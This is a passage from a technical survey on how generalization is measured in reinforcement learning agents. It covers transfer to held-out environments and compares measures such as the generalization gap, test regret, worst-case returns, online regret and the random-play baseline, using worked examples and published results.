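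The one-prompt results need the same caution because they rely heavily on MATH500 and Qwen models. Wu and colleagues found little sign of leakage on AIME 2025, a newer competition. On that test, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 6.7% to 10.8% when trained on the sail problem alone and to 14.6% when trained on 1,209 problems. One prompt no longer matches the full set, but the test has only 30 questions, so the difference is about one question.

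### Environments held out from training

The hardest test for agents is an environment that was not used in reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The table gives the larger model's scores, averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
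|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the agents gained 41 points in the environments they trained in and 3.4 points in other environments. They generalized much better to new tasks in the same environment. An agent trained only on the easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones.

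Transfer between environments depended on what they had in common. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list. More BabyAI tasks would not have corrected this, because they all include the list.

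Liu and colleagues got worse results with an eight-billion-parameter model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory. In their most complete set of runs, training in any one environment lowered success in each of the other three, by an average of 4.4 points across the 12 scores. But the model had first had SFT on examples from three of the four environments, because it could hardly do the laboratory tasks otherwise. Many of the losses are therefore forgetting rather than a failure to learn something transferable. Scores also fell in Sokoban, which was not part of the SFT data.

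Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by simply adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training episodes. An agent trained in WebShop with this text had a success rate of 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without it, and its WebShop score hardly changed. Some scores fell, but the total over the held-out environments rose in all six comparisons, by 6% to 43% in relative terms. Like random backgrounds in a game, the added text probably makes it harder for the agent to rely on incidental features of its observations.

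Held-out environments can also be built to exclude pretraining knowledge. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds. A program generates each world's people, articles about them, and questions such as who is the sister of a parent's friend. The agents did as well in a new fictional world of the same size as in the training world. Training also improved their performance on real-world questions, raising a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 25.5 to 48.4.

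Two of those benchmarks share the same structure of facts, but one uses real names and the other uses invented names. The difference in scores shows how much an agent benefits from what it remembers about the real world. For a model with three billion parameters, this difference was 8 points before training. It grew to 11 after training on real Wikipedia questions and disappeared after training in the fictional world. For another model, Phi-4-mini, however, the difference grew slightly even with fictional training. A matched pair of benchmarks can still reveal reliance on pretraining knowledge that a split of the training questions would not show.

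The agents in these studies trained in one environment, a sample of one, and agents transfer better when they train in more. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a coding agent's score on a benchmark of building whole software projects rose from 23.8% to 36.5% with 3,000 training environments and to 46.4% with 5,577, with no sign of levelling off. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that after training on about 2,000 agent tasks, a model scored 7.8 and 9.8 points higher on two outside benchmarks. *EnvFactory* (2026) found diminishing returns between 50 and 85 tool-use environments, although the last increase was only ten environments.

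The quality of training environments matters as well as their number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) improved generalization with less than 30% of an existing collection of environments, by removing poor ones and making the automatic checks stricter. It argues that reinforcement learning teaches an agent general habits for combining skills it already has. If so, the number of environments an agent needs depends partly on its pretraining, and the number measured for one model may not hold for another.

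## Which measures of generalization error can be defended

Researchers can compute several measures of generalization from an agent's returns in training and test environments, but they have not agreed on one. Different measures can rank the same policies in opposite orders. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) lists the practical drawbacks for drone racing. Some measures need the best possible lap for every track, which takes too much computation. Some count only whether the drone finished, not how fast it flew. Others compare raw rewards, although the reward scale differs between tasks.

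### Six candidates

Let $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy $\pi$ in the training and test environments, and let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be its return in environment $\theta$. A star marks the best achievable return, which for now means the average return a policy would get if it did as well as possible in each environment.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
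|---|---|---|
| Generalization gap | $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ | How far the training score overstates performance in new environments |
| Test return | $J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ | How well the policy does in new environments |
| Test regret | $J^*_{\text{test}}-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$ | How much more a policy could earn there |
| Regret given the training data $\mathcal{D}$ | $\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}[J_M(\pi')\mid\mathcal{D}]-\mathbb{E}[J_M(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}]$ | How much more a policy could earn on the basis of the same training experience |
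| Low-quantile return | Average of $J_\theta(\pi)$ over the share $\alpha$ of test environments where $\pi$ does worst | How well the policy does where it struggles most |
| Online regret | $\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J^*-J(\pi_k)\big)$, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$ | How much return the agent gave up while learning |

On a fixed test set, test return and test regret always rank policies in the same order, because the best achievable return is the same for all of them. Regret also measures how far a policy falls short of that best return, so a regret of 4 means that 4 more points were available. A return of 6 could be excellent or poor, depending on the best achievable return.

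"Best achievable" can mean different things, though. Ye and colleagues call a policy near-optimal "in instance" if it performs nearly as well as the best policy for each environment, and near-optimal "in expectation" if it performs nearly as well as the single policy with the best average across environments. The robot arm that can't observe gravity and always pushes with a compromise force of 5 has a regret of 1 by the first, stricter standard but 0 by the second.

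*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) and *MAMBA* (2024) use a version of the lenient standard for agents that can adapt during a test. They compare a policy's average performance with the best possible given the true distribution of environments but not the identity of the current environment. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also studies agents that adapt, but compares them with the best policy for the specific environment.

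Regret given the training data uses a still less demanding benchmark, the best policy that can be found from the training data alone. In the guessing game with three clothing labels, the policy that eliminates wrong guesses loses 0.5 points on average. Its regret against a policy given every label is 0.5, but its regret given the training data is 0, since no policy could do better with the same information. Repeating the top guess loses 8 points, so its regret given the training data is 7.5. This measure is the fairest way to judge a learning algorithm, but researchers can compute it only for toy problems.

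### Splitting test regret into three parts

Adding and subtracting the best training return and the policy's own training return splits test regret into three parts:

$$J^*_{\text{test}}-J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \underbrace{J^*_{\text{test}}-J^*_{\text{train}}}_{\text{difference in best returns}} + \underbrace{J^*_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{train}}(\pi)}_{\text{training regret}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{test}}(\pi)}_{\text{generalization gap}}.$$

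Suppose the best achievable return is 10 on both sets, so the difference in best returns is zero. The table compares a random policy with two trained ones.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Training regret | Gap | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The random policy ranks first by the gap and A ranks last. In new environments, A is the best of the three and the random policy is by far the worst. The gap is misleading here because it leaves out training regret, which makes up all of the random policy's test regret.

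The split also helps in choosing a remedy. Three quarters of A's test regret comes from its generalization gap, so more training levels or regularization might help. Almost all of B's test regret is training regret, so B probably needs longer training, a larger network or better exploration.

The difference in best returns matters when the test environments are harder or easier than the training environments. If the best achievable return is 10 in training and 8 in testing, a perfect policy has a gap of 2 and a test regret of 0, because the difference in best returns, 8 − 10 = −2, cancels the gap.

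This can happen even when both sets come from one distribution, if "best" means the best single policy for a set. In the earlier example with two policies that each get +1 or −1 at random, a learner that picks the policy with the higher return in one training environment averages a return of 0.5 in training and 0 in testing. Its training regret is 0 and its gap is 0.5. The best average return in new environments is also 0, so the test regret is 0 and the difference in best returns is −0.5.

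### Estimating the best return

Regret is useful only if researchers know or can estimate the best achievable return. Most environments provide no easy way to do this, but some do. In a small maze, researchers can compute the shortest route. In the Procgen game Heist, a solved level earns 10 points and an unsolved one earns none, so no policy can average more than 10.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a second policy directly in the test environment and using its return as the benchmark. Its experiments used tiny mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal, with rewards scaled so that regret could be at most 1. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed where the door was. In the test, both were always grey. An agent that saw the whole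 image had a training regret of 0.002 and an estimated test regret of 0.911. An agent that couldn't see the colours had no regret in training or in the test.

Unlike the ordinary generalization gap, this estimate also lets researchers find which part of a network is at fault. Hüyük and colleagues kept the layers that process the image and, in the test mazes, retrained only the layers that choose the action. That recovered 0.647 of the 0.911 points, so the image layers had kept most of the useful information. For a third agent, which couldn't see the door and had to rely on the colours, the same procedure recovered only 0.230 of 0.837 points.

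Hüyük and colleagues define overfitting as high test regret despite low training regret. This is better than defining it by the gap, because neither the random policy nor B would count as overfitted. But the definition still counts failures caused by distribution shift as overfitting, as in their experiment, where the training mazes never contained a grey door.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, applied the same idea to language models. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then compared their accuracy on the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap is the second copy's accuracy minus the first's, divided by the second's. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a seven-billion-parameter model. "RL" is reinforcement learning and "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning. On the training set, SFT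 used worked solutions.

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training set | RL on test set | SFT on training set | SFT on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

With reinforcement learning, access to the test questions made almost no difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough to judge how well these models generalize. A simpler reading is that the models generalized to new questions from the same source about as well as this training method allowed, and that the remaining errors were mostly training regret.

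Training in the test environment can give an estimate far below the best achievable performance, because it shows only what one particular method can reach there. The 74% accuracy in this experiment is not the best achievable on MATH, since a model that stored the answers would get 100%. Supervised fine-tuning on the test questions even left the model worse at MATH than before training.

Leaked test questions could also explain part of the result. The researchers rule this out because training improved on the original model, but Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also raises accuracy on leaked questions, so the improvement doesn't rule out leakage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence against leakage, having found similarly small differences with a Llama model and outside mathematics.

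They also found that averages can hide large failures. They trained five models, each on MATH problems of one difficulty level, and tested all of them on every level. The models' average scores were nearly identical, but on each of the harder levels, the model trained on that level did much better than the other four.

### Why test return comes first

Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the generalization gap as an additional one. If the test tasks resemble the tasks the policy will later perform, they think final performance is clearly what counts, as in supervised learning.

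They also give the best argument for the gap. Benchmark tasks in reinforcement learning are often very different from any real use, and results can change a lot with the task or the algorithm's settings. Suppose one algorithm has a higher test return than another but also a much larger gap. Someone choosing between them for a new setting may prefer the one with the smaller gap, because its performance there is less likely to fall far below its level in training.

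This argument assumes that an algorithm's gap carries over to a new setting even though its return may not. That is plausible for some algorithms, but it needs evidence. The argument is also relevant only if the user will have nothing but the training score. A company that trains a warehouse robot in simulation and can't test it before delivery has good reason to want a training score it can trust, so it might choose B over A. If the company can test the robot first, A's large gap does no harm, because it can ignore the training return of 9 and plan with the test return of 6.

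Kirk and colleagues see two other uses for the generalization gap. It can break ties between algorithms with very similar test returns and help users who care more about strong assurances than about the highest expected return. They add that a method that narrows the gap only by lowering the training return might still be worth having, since researchers could combine it with one that raises the training return.

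However, a small gap between average training and test scores isn't enough for assurances. If a policy scores 10 in 90% of environments and 0 in the rest, in both training and test, the gap is zero.

### The hardest environments

Average performance is a poor measure where individual failures matter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical policy that gets a high average by treating some patients very well and others very badly, and suggests reporting worst-case performance in such cases.

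The single worst return is an awkward measure because it depends on how many environments the researchers test. Adding more can only lower it. The average over the worst few percent doesn't have this problem. *No Regrets* (2024) describes a procedure for measuring it:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that can be solved.
2. Run the policy ten times on each level and find the $\alpha$ percent of levels with the lowest success rates.
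3. Run the policy on those levels again, and report the average success rate of the new runs.

The new runs are necessary because some levels look hard only by bad luck. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) calculate this effect for 2,000 levels, on each of which a policy has a 50% chance of success. With four runs per level, about 6% of the levels will have no successes and 25% will have one, so the worst quarter consists entirely of such levels. Its average success rate is 0.19, but running the policy on those levels again will give an average close to the true 0.5. This is the same selection effect that inflates the best training score, but in the opposite direction.

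The restriction to solvable levels also matters because a low return may only mean that a level is hard. Suppose the best achievable return is 2 on one level and 10 on another. One policy gets 2 and 5, and a second gets 1 and 9. The first policy is better by worst-case return, 2 against 1, but the second is better by worst-case regret, 1 against 5. These two measures can therefore rank policies differently, although average return and average regret always rank them the same way. If the measure is the success rate and a perfect policy could solve every level, the worst-case measures also agree, because a low success rate then always means high regret.

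*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) used the worst-case procedure to compare ways of choosing training levels. In two of its three test problems, the results roughly matched those of the ordinary tests. In the third, a set of grid mazes where regret could be calculated, choosing levels by regret led to much better performance on the worst solvable mazes than any other method.

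### Regret without a test set

Patterson and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps learning while in use has no separate training phase and no training data in the supervised sense. They therefore mostly score such an agent by the return it gets while learning. In their maze, the best route takes 15 steps and gives a discounted return of 0.86. One agent's return averaged 0.827 over all 30,000 steps of its learning, only about 0.03 below the best route's, even with the early episodes in which it wandered around included.

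Patterson and colleagues contrast online regret with the more familiar practice of pausing learning at intervals to test the current policy. Paused tests don't measure how the agent behaves while it learns, so an agent that explores recklessly may do well on them and still have high online regret. Online regret is the right measure for a system that treats patients or controls a power plant while it learns. If the system practises in a simulator first, paused tests are the right measure.

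Low online regret is evidence of generalization only if the environment keeps changing. In a game that never varies, an agent can achieve low regret by storing a good sequence of moves, as the Brute did in Atari. If every episode uses a new level, online return measures performance on new levels, but it still mixes how well the agent generalizes with how quickly it learns. Zhang and colleagues saw separating these two abilities as an advantage of splitting seeds into training and test sets.

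For agents that keep learning in a new environment after training, Ye and colleagues add up the regret over the first $K$ test episodes. With $K = 1$ this is ordinary test regret, but a larger $K$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose the best achievable return is 10. One agent scores 6 in every episode. Another scores 0 in its first five episodes while it explores, then 9 in each later one. After one episode, their regrets are 4 and 10. After 15 episodes, both have a total regret of 60, and after 100 the totals are 400 and 145. Which agent does better depends on $K$, so the comparison is meaningless unless the researchers state it.

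Theorists tend to prefer regret to the generalization gap. Wang and colleagues, who derive bounds on the gap, note that most earlier work compares a policy's expected return with that of the best policy. Calculating regret over $K$ episodes also requires no training score, so it can be used to compare a trained agent with one that learns from scratch.

### The random floor and the choice of action

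The best return is often unknown, but a random policy's return is easy to measure. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* calls this return the random floor and argues that researchers should report it with every gap. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, tested them on 100 others, and ran the random policy on the same levels.

The floor showed that results depend heavily on how the agent chooses actions during a test, which papers rarely discuss. A trained policy gives a probability to each of the 15 possible actions. The agent can draw an action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. The table gives average returns on new levels for the same trained networks under both rules.

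| Game | Random floor | Actions drawn at random | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

The Miner policies score five times the floor when actions are sampled and about half the floor when the most probable action is always taken. Keshari suggests that an agent which always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating moves that fail, whereas sampling would eventually produce a different move. This would be the same problem as in the guessing game, where agents kept repeating a wrong label. Keshari did not test this explanation directly, but did test another. Several of Miner's 15 actions do the same thing, so the most probable behaviour might not be chosen because its probability is split between them. Adding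 up the probabilities of equivalent actions did not improve the scores.

The gap also depends on how the agent chooses actions. In Miner, the gap is 1.55 when the agent samples actions from its policy and 0.61 when it always takes the most probable one, even though it performs much worse in the second case. In Heist, taking the most probable action gives a gap of 0.71, but this is the difference between returns of 1.16 and 0.45, both far below what random play earns. Random play has a gap of 0.39 in Heist even though it can't have memorized anything, so either the training levels happened to be slightly easier or it got luckier on them.

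Keshari also checked the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions from the policy for agents like PPO. In nine, the evaluation code inherits this rule from elsewhere instead of setting it explicitly. Six projects report a running average collected during training, which mixes the scores of several versions of the policy. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong. Comparing training and test levels under the same rule is fair, but it could mislead to compare these results with scores obtained under the other rule.

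Keshari trained the agents for only 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million and left out a standard step that rescales the rewards. The agents averaged only 0.19 on new levels, on a scale where 0 is trivial play and 1 is the maximum. A policy that strongly prefers one action in each situation behaves almost the same under both rules, as in StarPilot. If longer training made the Miner policies favor one action more strongly, the difference between 5.93 and 0.60 would probably shrink. Keshari did not extend the Miner runs, but did train on Heist for 25 million steps, where taking the most probable actions still scored only 0.92 on new levels.

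Scoring above random play is also a low standard. Procgen sets the bottom of its scale at the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, which is 5 in CoinRun. Keshari's CoinRun agents score 5.72, which is clearly better than random play but only slightly better than that policy.

Patterson and colleagues recommend including both a random baseline and a very strong one, such as an agent with access to extra information. With a lower reference $G^-$ and an upper reference $G^*$, researchers can rescale a return $G$ to

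$$\frac{G-G^-}{G^*-G^-}.$$

In the worked example, with random play as the lower reference, A scores $(6-2)/(10-2) = 0.5$ in the test and B scores 0.44. Rescaling allows averaging over games with different reward scales, but the result depends on the chosen references, so a report should also include the raw returns.

### What a report has to state

A figure for generalization error is hard to interpret, and often impossible to compare with others, without five pieces of information:

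- what the researchers drew separately for training and testing, such as seeds, levels or whole games, and how many of each
- the distribution of the training environments and the distribution of the test environments
- how the agent chose its actions, which should be the same in training and test scores
- whether the agent could adapt during the test, through memory or further learning, and over how many episodes
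- the returns of a random policy on both sets, and the best achievable or best known return

The choice of test distribution can determine which method scores best. Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. For three of the robots, the best method on random mixtures of mild terrain was not the best on terrain types held out from training, such as regular staircases and trenches. One robot, Barkour, solved 60.1% of the random levels when trained with a method that moves it to harder terrain after each success, and 31.1% when trained with a method that favours levels it solves about half the time. On the held-out terrain, it solved 42.8% and 45.2% respectively, a statistical tie.

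The draw of test levels can also affect the result. Procgen picks different test levels each time unless researchers fix the seed. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three draws of test levels. The p-value for the difference in test return (the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference between the same networks would be significant on one draw but not on another.

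The longer Heist runs are an example of a full report. Keshari trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels and tested them on 100 other levels from the same generator. During the test, the agents sampled actions from their learned policies, and their networks did not change. They averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the new ones, out of a maximum of 10. A random policy averaged 3.54 and 3.15. The agents' test regret of 7.00 is therefore the sum of a training regret of 3.06 and a generalization gap of 3.94. The random policy's test regret is almost the same, at 6.85.
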